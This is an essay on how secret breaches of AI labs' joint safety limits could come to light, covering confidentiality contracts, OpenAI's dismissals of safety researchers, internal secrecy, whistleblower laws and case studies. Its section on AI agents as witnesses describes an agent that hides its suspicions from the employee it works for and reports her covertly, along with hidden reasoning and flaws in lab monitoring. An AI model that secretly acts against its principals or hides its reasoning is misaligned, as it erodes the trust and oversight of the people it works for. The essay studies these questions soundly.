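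Secrecy about the contract makes this worse, because people who are forbidden to admit that an agreement exists can't easily discuss it with others who signed it, and each may suppose that everyone else's lawyer has advised silence. Liguori said in Ette Media's *Public still unaware of Google’s complicity* (2026) that the boundaries people perceive differ from "the real boundaries". She discovered Google's by speaking, and within about two weeks the company had told her former colleagues that it would not enforce the clause.

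The effect of these clauses is easy to overestimate, however. Many of Liguori's colleagues looked at their contracts only after she had spoken, so some had probably forgotten the clause or never noticed it, and it can't have kept those people quiet. Loyalty, or worry about the next job, may explain more of the silence. In 2026, two years after OpenAI had dropped its lifetime ban, the employees who knew about the wiki kept quiet, and they blamed pressure from executives.

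### The case for confidentiality

The law more or less obliges a lab to use confidentiality agreements. It protects trade secrets only if their owner took reasonable measures to keep them secret, and a court deciding whether a lab had done so would look first for agreements signed by its staff. A lab that let its engineers discuss their work freely might lose the right to stop a competitor from using its training methods.

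Security is an even stronger reason to restrict what staff can say. A former employee who wants to show that a lab's safeguards are weak might reveal which wording gets a model to give instructions for making a nerve agent. The public would learn that the lab was careless, but anyone who wants to make a nerve agent would also learn the wording. Details of how a lab guards its model weights are just as sensitive.

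Labs also need people to argue frankly. A safety researcher should be able to write in an internal memo that a model is not ready, and a manager should be able to reply that the risk is small, without either of them worrying that the exchange will end up in a newspaper. If such memos often leaked, lawyers would tell staff to write less down. The researcher would then find it harder to object, and an investigator would later find fewer records. A leaked memo can also look like proof of a scandal even when colleagues had good reasons to overrule the person who wrote it.

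Confidentiality may even increase the number of potential witnesses. When the employee sued Google over its agreements, a spokesperson told Fortune (2016) that the company had an "open internal culture" and often shared product launches and confidential business information with staff. Google had an interest in saying so, but the point is sound. A lab that trusts its staff to keep secrets can show hundreds of them the training schedule. If it lost that trust, it would probably show the schedule to only twenty people, and far fewer could notice a broken safety commitment.

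The need for confidentiality does little to justify a lifetime ban on criticism, since calling a lab careless gives away no secrets. The better defence of non-disparagement clauses is that departures can be bitter and a former employee may know only part of the story, while the company often can't reply without revealing private facts about other people. That could justify a short-term mutual promise not to disparage, made in return for a fair payment.

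### Whether a narrow exception would help

Silence contracts do the most damage to the third of the six links between a secret breach and a rival's response, in which the insider tells someone. They also weaken the fourth, because an insider who does speak will usually choose a lawyer, a regulator or a trusted reporter over a competitor, and the news may go no further. They weaken the fifth because a frightened source stays anonymous and brings no documents, so the rival has little reason to believe the report. Bans on criticism also make it harder for rivals to judge a lab from what its former staff say, because people who can safely offer only praise may praise the lab or stay silent whatever they think of it.

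Labs that agreed on a joint limit could write an exception into their staff contracts. It might let current and former employees and contractors tell a named law firm acting for all the labs that their employer had broken one of a short list of limits. They could give the date and nature of the breach, but no code, model weights or training methods. The firm would question the witness and, if it found the report credible, would have to tell the other labs within, say, five days. American trade-secrets law already makes a similar exception for reports of lawbreaking made in confidence to a lawyer or an official, and this one would extend the idea to broken promises.

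Such an exception would remove the legal obstacle at the third link and let the news reach the rivals quickly. Reports would be more believable, because the firm would know who the witness was and could ask for details. The exception would also help staff recognise a breach, since every contract would list the limits. Most of the labs' reasons for confidentiality would still apply, though the firm would have to be very careful with dates and chip counts, which competitors would want. A deliberately false report could still do harm, so the exception should protect only people who honestly and reasonably believe what they say.

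The labs would have to make the exception binding on one another. If each lab only adopted it as a policy, a lab planning to cheat could withdraw it before doing so, much as Google could withdraw its assurance to former staff. Publishing the standard contract would make such a change easier to spot.

The exception would have helped more with some of the lapses at OpenAI than with others. Anyone who knew first-hand that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval could have reported that clear fact in 2022, if the approval had been one of the listed limits. The Superalignment team could have reported its shortage of chips, but the law firm would have been as unsure as everyone else about what 20% meant. An exception also would not expose a breach known only to a few loyal people, because they would not want to report it.

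## Dismissals and tighter secrecy inside the labs

A lab can discourage staff from talking without going to court over a contract. After the Astra leak of 1 September 2026, OpenAI began looking for the source. On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni.

### What OpenAI and the researchers say

A second Journal article on 22 October gave the fullest account of the investigation, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarises it. At meetings in September, security staff asked each of the researchers to unlock his or her own phone and then to show any chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, and found that some of them had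 set their messages to him to disappear. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) reports that OpenAI considered Signal an unapproved channel but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

OpenAI has been much less specific in public. In its first statement, it said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no example.

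Korbak and colleagues replied on 8 October in a letter to three bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. The researchers denied leaking the Astra design and answered a separate accusation against each of them.

Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. The letter says that OpenAI was still writing its rules for such work at the time, and that he tried to follow them as they stood. He says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR.

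Balesni's work on commitments between labs meant talking to outsiders. He says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He says the company complained in his exit call that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

Wang had access to an executive's inbox for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove her access, but the department did not. She says she later opened a sensitive email by accident, told the executive within minutes and again asked IT to remove her access.

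The letter also mentions a rumour about a board-level memo that someone had shared. The three say that OpenAI never raised it with them and that they believe it is based on a mistake.

OpenAI responded the next day, saying it had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said all three had broken the rules more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. An unnamed research leader told staff in a memo that OpenAI strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations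 to admit outside auditors, keep models monitorable and let safety researchers talk openly with outside experts. None of these statements describes what Korbak, Balesni or Wang individually did.

### What is still unknown

Nobody has said publicly what information left the company. Bloomberg reported that some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, according to Nolan, while the Journal's account mentions model designs. Nobody has publicly identified the source of the Astra leak.

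The two sides may disagree more about what counts as sensitive than about what happened. Balesni's account implies that he shared edited material with people outside the company. Outsiders can't judge whether he edited out enough without seeing the material, and OpenAI has an obvious reason not to publish it.

Greenblatt's position adds to the difficulty, because OpenAI had given him access to some of its records for the Hugging Face investigation and he had also publicly criticised the Astra design. Messaging him about the agents could have been part of someone's job, while messaging him about Astra could have been a serious breach of the rules, even if both messages were sent in the same chat. If the messages have disappeared, the researchers cannot use them to clear themselves either.

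*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter of 29 October to OpenAI from twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas. They asked what the three people OpenAI dismissed had shared, with whom and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and wanted answers by 13 November. They pointed out that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter, in August, had not mentioned two employees' warnings to executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The New York Times later reported those warnings.

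The same letter says OpenAI has paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and asks it to continue the pause until independent oversight exists. If OpenAI quietly resumed some of this work, outsiders would depend on its staff to tell them.

### Whether the law should protect talking to safety groups

Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, withheld judgement on the dismissals. He wrote that whistleblowers in California are protected when they report to the government or inside their company, but not when they go to private third parties or the press. He knew of no law that protected disclosures to an outside safety organisation, and thought there probably shouldn't be one.

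Nolan quotes Bullock's comment without any reasons for that last opinion, but some are easy to see. Anyone can found a safety organisation. If the law protected disclosures to all of them, an employee could give a training recipe to a two-person charity with poor security, or to a consultant who also advised a competitor, and the lab could do nothing. A government agency at least has legal duties when handling secrets.

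By contrast, whistleblower advocates Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Koch (2026) point out in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI promised in the White House accord to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Two days later, it reportedly dismissed people for allegedly sharing information with evaluators. They argue that under voluntary self-policing, a company "shares only what it wants and hides the rest". They add that OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face had announced the breach.

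Their argument is strongest for evaluators to whom a lab has already given access. If the lab can dismiss an employee for answering an evaluator's question too fully, the evaluator will learn little beyond what the lab's managers want it to know. A right to speak candidly to evaluators under contract with the lab would address much of this problem without protecting disclosures to any group that calls itself a safety group. That right would have covered Korbak's conversations with METR, but perhaps not Balesni's with other outsiders. Korbak also says that OpenAI gave him no details of what he had done wrong.

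### Why labs have tightened security

Labs have good reason to fear theft. Someone who steals a model's weights gets the product of perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars of computing and can remove the model's safeguards. A thief can also use a stolen training method to build new models. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of the company's technology from employees' discussions. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade-secret theft for taking thousands of pages about Google's AI systems to benefit China.

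Two weeks after the dismissals, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, after the company found a recorder hidden in a conference room that executives used for highly confidential meetings. Prosecutors allege that people discussed research, product plans and business opportunities there (Compton and Casiano, 2026, *Saudi national accused of planting recording device in OpenAI executive conference room*). OpenAI said the engineer had planted the device a few days before it was found, according to a CNBC article quoted in Slashdot's *FBI Arrests Saudi OpenAI Employee For Planting Recording Device In Conference Room* (2026). The allegation is unproven, and the discovery probably came too late to have influenced the dismissals, but it will make restrictions on staff much easier to defend.

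In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a Superalignment team member who had argued for tighter security at the company, over an alleged leak. The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* broke the news. Aschenbrenner said in an interview that June that the leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. He said that when he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He had also sent some board members a memo in which he called OpenAI's protection against foreign spies "egregiously insufficient", and he said the company told him the memo was a major reason it dismissed him instead of giving him a warning. OpenAI said that the security concerns he raised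 had not led to his departure.

His case resembles Balesni's. Each man says he edited material before sharing it with outside researchers. In both cases OpenAI treated the sharing as a breach of trust, and the public has not seen the document. The cases show that an employee can lose their job over a document they believed was harmless. They don't show that OpenAI dismisses people who expose broken safety commitments, because neither man is known to have revealed one.

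By 2025 OpenAI had become much stricter about secrecy. In July of that year the Financial Times reported that the company had sped up its security changes after the Chinese firm DeepSeek released a rival model in January. Under a practice staff called "tenting", employees developing the o1 model could discuss it in shared offices only with colleagues who had also been admitted to the project. The company also kept some of its technology on computers isolated from other networks, required fingerprint scans for certain rooms and blocked unapproved internet connections.

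Other labs have taken comparable steps. Dario Amodei said in a 2023 interview that Anthropic limited how many people knew about each discovery that made training more efficient. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced that two people would have to approve access to the weights and that it would limit how fast data could leave its systems. Google DeepMind's safety framework calls for stronger protection of weights as models become more dangerous. Meta dismissed about 20 employees in early 2025 for sharing confidential information outside the company and said it expected to dismiss more.

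### What each measure does to a potential witness

Suppose a lab promises not to start a large training run before March, then secretly starts one in January. In a lab with few internal barriers, many employees would find out, because the run would appear on a shared list of jobs waiting for chips and people would complain in a chat channel about the chips it was using. Under tenting, only people admitted to the project would know about the run, and the lab could choose them partly for their discretion.

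People inside the tent would also know less. A data engineer might spend a month cleaning text for a project called Juniper without learning whether it was the forbidden run or a small experiment. A data centre technician might see ten thousand chips working at full power and never hear the project's name. Together they could work out what was happening, but the rules forbid them to discuss their work with each other. Tenting therefore weakens the second link, recognising a breach, as well as the first.

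Access records make leaking riskier. If twelve people opened a schedule before it appeared in a newspaper, the security team has only twelve suspects. A company can also identify a leaker from the text itself. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, has said that his car company Tesla once sent staff an email that looked identical in every copy but had a different pattern of one or two spaces between sentences. Ten gaps are enough to tell 1,024 people apart. A careful source will therefore describe a document from memory instead of handing it over, which gives a rival less reason to believe the report.

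The requests to see personal phones took OpenAI's search beyond its own systems. Disappearing messages are an ordinary precaution against hackers, and an obvious one for someone who wants to report wrongdoing. After October, OpenAI employees have to consider that using them may make them look guilty.

Remaining staff may become cautious even if they have nothing to report. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if last month's normal conduct was now grounds for dismissal, everyone at OpenAI was "left guessing where the line is". An engineer who isn't sure whether she may discuss a skipped test with a friend at METR will probably say nothing, and her friend won't know to ask. The three have an interest in describing the damage as serious, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. Before the dismissals, staff were willing to speak up, and 394 of them signed the July letter on pacing.

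These measures have not stopped leaks from OpenAI. Somebody leaked the Astra design more than a year after the Financial Times described the new restrictions, and the Journal's story about the phones presumably came from people who knew about the search. Suddenly restricting who can know about a large project can also attract attention, especially if the lab has just promised not to run any.

A more open lab would not necessarily leak more. OpenAI's executives told employees about the 2023 hack at a company-wide meeting that April, but the public learned of it only when the New York Times reported it in July 2024. Hundreds of people must have known for about fifteen months. The employees may have agreed with the executives that the hack didn't need to be made public. Tenting therefore probably matters most when at least one of the employees it excludes would have objected to what the lab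 was doing.

### What happens when AI does the research

Even with all these measures, some people have to know what the lab is doing, because someone must write the code, start the run and deal with its failures. Automation could make many of these people unnecessary. *AIs as Whistleblowers*, an essay written with feedback from the research group GovAI, argues that as AI systems take over research, employees may lose the detailed knowledge they would need to report misconduct.

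A few years ago, the secret run in January would have needed one team to prepare the data, another to arrange the chips, and someone to watch for errors overnight. With capable AI agents, a single research director could describe the goal and have the agents do all this. The director's colleagues might see only a higher computing bill. Breaching a waiting period would take even fewer people, since the new model would do the forbidden research itself.

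Automated agents partly offset this by leaving records of much of their work in code changes, messages and logs. One employee with permission to read them could perhaps quickly reconstruct what once took many witnesses to describe. The essay notes that Anthropic's safety policy already includes plans for far more extensive monitoring of automated research. But a lab decides who may read such logs, and would first restrict access if it wanted to hide a breach.

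### AI systems as witnesses

The essay proposes that AI agents already working inside an AI company, rather than special informers, should report misconduct. They would get a channel for reports and training in when to use it. Research agents can read files and staff messages, and they have no salary or career to lose.

In one of the essay's examples, an agent reviews its earlier conversations with an employee and finds that she has asked it to leave a failed test out of an incident report, play down a dangerous behaviour in a published safety document, and prepare statements for an outside audit that contradict the company's data. The agent finishes its current task as usual, doesn't tell her what it suspects, and records the evidence where only reviewers and the company's monitors can see it.

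In another example, about false alarms, an agent notices that someone has removed three cases from a safety test, calling them "flaky". It finds that two senior engineers approved the change and that better tests have replaced the old ones, so it files no report. This is usually sensible. In a secret breach, though, senior people would have approved everything, and there might well be a plausible explanation on file. An agent that gives much weight to their approval would miss the breaches that matter most to a rival lab.

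Some models already do something like this without being trained to. The essay quotes Anthropic's safety document for Claude Opus 4.7, which reported such behaviour only in test scenarios where an organisation was deliberately concealing serious harm. Anthropic regards the behaviour as unintended and recommends against giving these models powerful tools in settings where they might come across evidence of grave wrongdoing by the institution they work for.

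There is a good case for that caution. An agent may lack context that any employee would have, and thousands of agents could bury a few true reports under mistaken ones. Someone might plant false evidence to ruin a colleague. The agent might also need to hide some of its reasoning from the person it works for to keep a suspect from noticing, and a misaligned system could use reasoning hidden from its users to plan something harmful. The essay suggests that monitors should still be able to read everything, but METR and Redwood found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring when they tested it in the summer. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working systems, but METR has not checked this.

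The main difficulty for rival labs is who receives the report. An internal channel helps when the culprit is a thief or a rogue manager, but if the chief executive ordered the breach, the report may go to people who already know about it. An external channel would avoid this problem but could expose trade secrets on the word of an unreliable witness. The essay leaves open when an agent should use one.

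A lab also trains the AI agents that might report on it. A company planning to break a promise could first train its agents not to report it, or disconnect the reporting channel, and its rivals would see no difference from outside. The rivals would need a way to check that the agents in use would still report a broken promise and that the channel still worked. That amounts to inspection, although checking a channel might be less intrusive than reading a company's research files.

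### Keeping weights secret and compliance visible

Much of a lab's security has little effect on who knows whether it keeps its promises. In 2024 researchers at RAND advised labs to reduce the number of people with access to model weights, which a lab could do without hiding its training schedule from anyone. Limits on outgoing data protect the weights because the files are so large. At ten megabytes a second, a two-terabyte model would take more than two days to transfer. Those limits don't stop an employee from remembering that a training run began on the ninth of January and telling someone outside the lab.

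| Fact about the lab | Value to a thief or competitor | Value for checking a joint limit |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Very high | Almost none |
| Training methods and model design | High | High only if the limit covers design |
| Start date and rough size of a training run | Some, for guessing a launch date | High |
| Whether a promised safety test took place | Low | High |
| When a new model began doing research | Some | High |

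A lab could therefore record the facts in the last three rows in an internal register that every employee can read. It would list the date and approximate size of each large run, each promised test with the day it was done, and the day each new model may begin research. It would contain no code, training recipes or weights. The data engineer working on Juniper could check whether Juniper was listed, and the technician could ask why so many chips were busy when the register showed nothing running.

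A lab that meant to cheat would leave the forbidden training run out of the register it gives to all its staff. Anyone who knew about the run could then see that the register was false, even without knowing the details of the agreement. The register would carry a commercial risk, since a departing employee could tell a competitor roughly when to expect the next model. A lab that wants its rivals to keep their side of a pause may accept that risk.

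Limits on a model's design are harder for employees to check. If the labs had agreed to restrict the loops in models like Astra, the register could state that a model was within the limit, but most employees could not verify this without seeing the design, which tenting is meant to keep secret. A lab could admit a few safety researchers to every restricted project to check compliance, but it would still choose them and could still dismiss them.

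## Whistleblower laws and the people who use them

Employees of frontier labs have stronger legal protection when they take a concern to the government than when they take it to a safety group or a newspaper. In California, the most specific protection comes from SB 53, an AI safety law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The EU has its own rules, and Congress has been considering a federal bill. Legislators designed all three for reports to regulators, so a rival lab may learn nothing from a report that the law fully protects.

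### What SB 53 protects

The whistleblower chapter of California's *SB 53* applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It gives the most protection to "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include a model theft that leads to someone's injury, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring. A safety tester is therefore a covered employee, but an engineer who keeps the chips running probably isn't. Changes to the bill removed contractors from the protections, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

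A covered employee may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, but only if it comes from a "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over a billion dollars of damage. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways: by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, which discusses an earlier draft of the bill, gives an example of a danger that such a list leaves out: a lab's tests show that its model gives excellent guidance on using conventional explosives in terrorist attacks. The final list also omits conventional explosives, so that part of the law would probably not protect an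 employee who reported this danger.

She may also report a violation of SB 53's rules for developers. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an online copy of the statute, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance or its management of catastrophic risk. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. SB 53 therefore turned some voluntary promises into legal duties, because a lab must keep any promise in its framework for as long as it remains there.

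The employee can take her report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above her or a colleague in a safety role who has the power to investigate, and no contract can stop her. If the lab punishes her and she sues, she has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The lab then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. A judge can order the lab to stop punishing her while the case goes on, and must consider whether the punishment would frighten her colleagues. If she wins, the court can make the lab pay her legal fees. The statute offers no reward for a correct report.

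The shift in the burden of proof could matter a good deal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and an employee in her position would struggle to prove retaliation if she bore the whole burden of proof. But SB 53 might not have helped her, because harm to children from a chatbot is unlikely to meet the law's definition of a catastrophic risk.

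Staff outside the safety teams depend on an older section of California's Labor Code, which protects people who report violations of any law to the government or inside their company. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, point out that every employee is protected when reporting a violation of SB 53, but only safety staff are protected when reporting a catastrophic risk that breaks no rule. They also regret that legislators cut protection for outside evaluation organisations at the last minute. A confidentiality agreement can still stop an evaluator from telling a regulator that a lab skipped a promised test.

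### An engineer who sees her lab break a limit

Suppose three labs agree not to use a much more capable new model for AI research until 60 days after its training ends. On day ten, an engineer in San Francisco who maintains one lab's computing clusters notices the new model designing experiments for its successor. That same week, her chief executive assures the other two labs that the model is idle.

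Breaking the agreement doesn't in itself violate SB 53, but it does if the lab has copied the 60-day limit into its published framework. In that case the engineer can safely report it, even though she doesn't work on safety. But a lab may change its framework, and has 30 days to publish the change and a justification. It could arguably drop the limit on day nine, start using the model on day ten and tell the public on day 39. The framework also doesn't have to cover models below the computing threshold, so it could leave out a capable model trained with less computing.

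If the limit appears only in a private agreement, the engineer's best argument may rest on the chief executive's assurance. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk isn't limited to public ones, and the labs presumably agreed on the waiting period to manage such a risk. Breaking a limit in secret, unlike breaking it openly, nearly always requires a false statement. No court has yet ruled on whether a false assurance to a competitor would count, and the lab could reply that the chief executive hadn't heard about the experiments and spoke in good faith.

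Suppose she reports the breach to the attorney general on day 12. The office may pass her report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, but must first seriously consider trade secrets and security. The public can't obtain the report under California's public records law. From January 2027 the attorney general must publish a yearly summary of such reports, limited to anonymous, combined figures. The other two labs might learn from it that the office had reviewed nine reports, but not which companies they concerned. They probably wouldn't hear of the breach unless the attorney general sued, and an investigation thorough enough to support a lawsuit would almost certainly take longer than the 48 days left.

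The engineer could tell a friend at another lab directly, but SB 53 wouldn't protect her. Legislators have a reason not to protect disclosures to rivals. LawAI argues that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a competitor's weights and training methods just by hiring someone who had access to them. That argument is much weaker against a narrow exception for the date and nature of a breach.

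### The EU's rules

A 2019 EU directive protects whistleblowers, and since 2 August 2026 the AI Act has extended it to people who report infringements of the act. The directive is broader than SB 53. It protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees, whatever their role, provided that they learned of the infringement through work and had reasonable grounds to believe that what they reported was true. An employer that punishes someone after a report has to prove that it had other reasons. The EU's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, also runs a channel where people can report anonymously.

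A broken promise counts only if it also infringes the AI Act or defeats the purpose of one of its rules. The act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a lab that ignored its own 60-day limit might be failing to do so. But the act mainly covers models on the European market, so a company that uses a new model internally in California could fall outside it until the company releases that model in Europe.

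The engineer's location also matters. Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders might take their concerns to the AI Office if they find no expert office at home. She could contact it, but if her San Francisco lab then dismissed her, she would probably have no European court to turn to, because national courts in the EU enforce the directive against employers in the EU. A colleague in the company's Dublin office would be in a much better position, while staff in London have to rely on British law.

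The directive differs most from the American approach in sometimes protecting people who go public. As a rule, they must first report to an authority and give it three months to respond, or up to six in some cases. They can skip this step if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the public is in imminent danger or that the authority is unlikely to deal with the matter properly. Three months is longer than the waiting period in the example, so the Dublin colleague would have to argue that the breach was an emergency. If she succeeded, the rivals would learn of the breach from the press.

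### The American bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025 with support from both parties. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They would not have to show that anyone broke a law. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not read "substantial and specific danger" in older laws as requiring a catastrophe, so the bill would also cover more dangers than SB 53.

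The security clause seems to fit Leopold Aschenbrenner's case. He says OpenAI fired him partly over a memo warning board members about foreign spies. If the bill had been law in 2024, he could at least have argued that the memo was a protected report to people with the power to act on it.

Someone who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to federal court if the department hadn't decided within 180 days. Remedies would include getting the job back, double the lost pay with interest, and legal costs. Employees could not sign these rights away, and a company could not force them into private arbitration first.

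Our engineer would still have to describe a danger. If she reported only that the lab started on day ten instead of day 60, she would be describing a broken promise. She would come much closer to what the bill covers by reporting that the lab is letting a model that deceived its testers write the training code for the next one. She would also have to be careful about documents, because the bill protects only lawful acts and the immunity in federal trade-secrets law covers reports of suspected lawbreaking. If she sent a regulator confidential files about a danger that broke no law, the company might argue that sending them was unlawful.

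The bill also protects reports to members of Congress, who are more likely than any regulator to make them public. The Constitution shields members from lawsuits over what they say in debate, so a senator could read the engineer's account aloud on the day it arrived. Whether a senator would do so depends on politics, and a careful one would want to check the account first.

By late August 2026, Congress had not voted on the proposal. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. Sayidali and colleagues thought this was the proposal's best chance of a vote. Another proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, would make the leading state whistleblower laws a national standard, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. The AI Whistleblower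 Initiative (AIWI), a campaign group, supports Grassley's bill but wants a stronger version.

The table assumes that the lab had put the 60-day limit in its published framework.

| Whom the engineer tells | California law | EU rules, if she works in the EU | US bill, if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager who could stop the breach | Protected | Protected if it infringes the AI Act | Protected if she sees a serious danger |
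| A regulator | Protected | Protected if it infringes the AI Act | Protected if she sees a serious danger |
| A member of Congress | Unclear | Not protected | Protected if she sees a serious danger |
| A newspaper | Not protected | Protected in an emergency or if officials fail to act | Not protected |
| A rival lab | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

### Thirty people who reported wrongdoing

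Legal protection only helps if people use it. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) looked for patterns among people who had reported wrongdoing in other fields. They drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, one kept by the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation, and the others by Wikipedia. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, most commonly intelligence and energy. Beri spent one and a half to three hours on each case, reading interviews, news reports and academic work.

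At least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, mostly executives or mid-level employees. At least 87% seem to have acted partly for moral reasons, but at least a third also had a grudge and about a quarter had a financial motive. A former employee whom a lab dismisses as disgruntled may therefore have a grudge and still be right about the facts.

Between 57% and 67% of the 30 whistleblowers suffered retaliation. The figure is a range because the record was unclear in some cases. Employers unjustly dismissed between 20% and 30%. Four people, or 13%, are known to have received death threats, and three of them worked for private companies. Four of the 30 are known to have sought anonymity. All four got it at first, but two later lost it: Chelsea Manning, who gave US military files to WikiLeaks, and Reality Winner, who leaked an intelligence report to The Intercept.

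The cases moved slowly compared with the timescale of a pacing agreement. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, but a 60-day breach could begin and end in that time. Where the wrongdoing was continuous and its end is known, it typically lasted about three years. However, many of these people were reporting frauds or unsafe practices with no obvious deadline, and an engineer who knew that a limit expired in seven weeks might report sooner.

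Beri and Baker acknowledge several weaknesses in their sample. It contains only famous whistleblowers who succeeded in exposing something. Anonymous sources make worse news stories, so the true share of whistleblowers who stay anonymous is probably well above 13%. The retaliation rate may also be inaccurate, since a dismissal helps make a case famous. With only 30 cases, replacing two or three would noticeably change every percentage. Other research supports some of the findings. For example, a study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers, who stood to gain financially, found that their top three motives were integrity, justice and altruism.

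These cases, like the exposed lapses at OpenAI, can't show how many other people saw wrongdoing and kept quiet, which is what a rival lab would most need to know.

Beri and Baker recommend paying whistleblowers a share of the fine. The SEC pays between 10% and 30%, and they suggest more for AI unless the fines are very large. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so even a 30% share would be only $300,000, far less than the $1.7 million in equity that Daniel Kokotajlo thought he was giving up. Paying for reports also attracts bad ones, so an AI office would need enough experts to find the few that matter. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people, though awards can take years, so these figures don't show how many of the tips were accurate.

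Staff at the labs doubt that the government has such experts. In an AIWI survey of frontier lab employees, every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Ganz and Koch cite this result without giving the number of respondents, and Koch founded AIWI. They add that California's attorney general has begun hiring an AI expert.

### Reporting inside the lab

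Half of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied first reported to someone inside their organisation. By their last report, at least 83% had gone outside it. A lab that deals with a breach when it is first reported internally may never have to explain it to anyone else.

Some labs had such channels before the law required them. Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024 promised staff an anonymous way to report possible breaches of the policy itself, which is unusually close to what a joint limit would need. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns the same month, after the dispute over its exit agreements. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, found that of seven leading developers, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy.

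In 2025 AIWI began a campaign to get all the labs to publish their whistleblowing policies. Employees can show a published policy to a lawyer before they trust it, outsiders can notice if a company weakens it, and other companies can copy its better ideas. Publishing does a lab little harm, since a document about where to send a complaint contains no training secrets. The campaign also asked for evidence that the systems work, such as how many reports they receive, because a company can have a well-written policy and still leave reports unread.

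SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, but not to publish their whistleblowing policy. The company must send monthly updates to an employee who makes a report, and must share reports at least quarterly with its directors and officers, except any officer the report accuses. Excluding that officer is sensible if one executive ordered a breach without the board's knowledge, but if the whole leadership approved the breach, no one who receives the report would object.

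The timetable is also too slow for a short limit. If the engineer's lab let her use the channel and she reported on day 12, her first update could arrive on day 42, and the directors might not see the report until after day 60. A joint agreement could set a faster timetable, for instance by requiring each lab to send any report of a broken limit to an independent director within two days. If the labs published their policies, each could at least check that the others had such a rule.

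### Hiding who made the report

Anonymity is hard to keep when few people know the secret. Suppose only five people know about a lab's early experiments, and an auditor arrives the week after one of them files a report. The lab never sees the report, but it can guess that one of the five sent it.

Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, propose that the auditor choose its targets partly at random, so that an audited lab can't be sure anybody reported it. Their auditor counts the reports about each lab since that lab's last audit. Before each decision, it adds random noise to every count, then audits the lab with the highest noisy count and resets that lab's count to zero.

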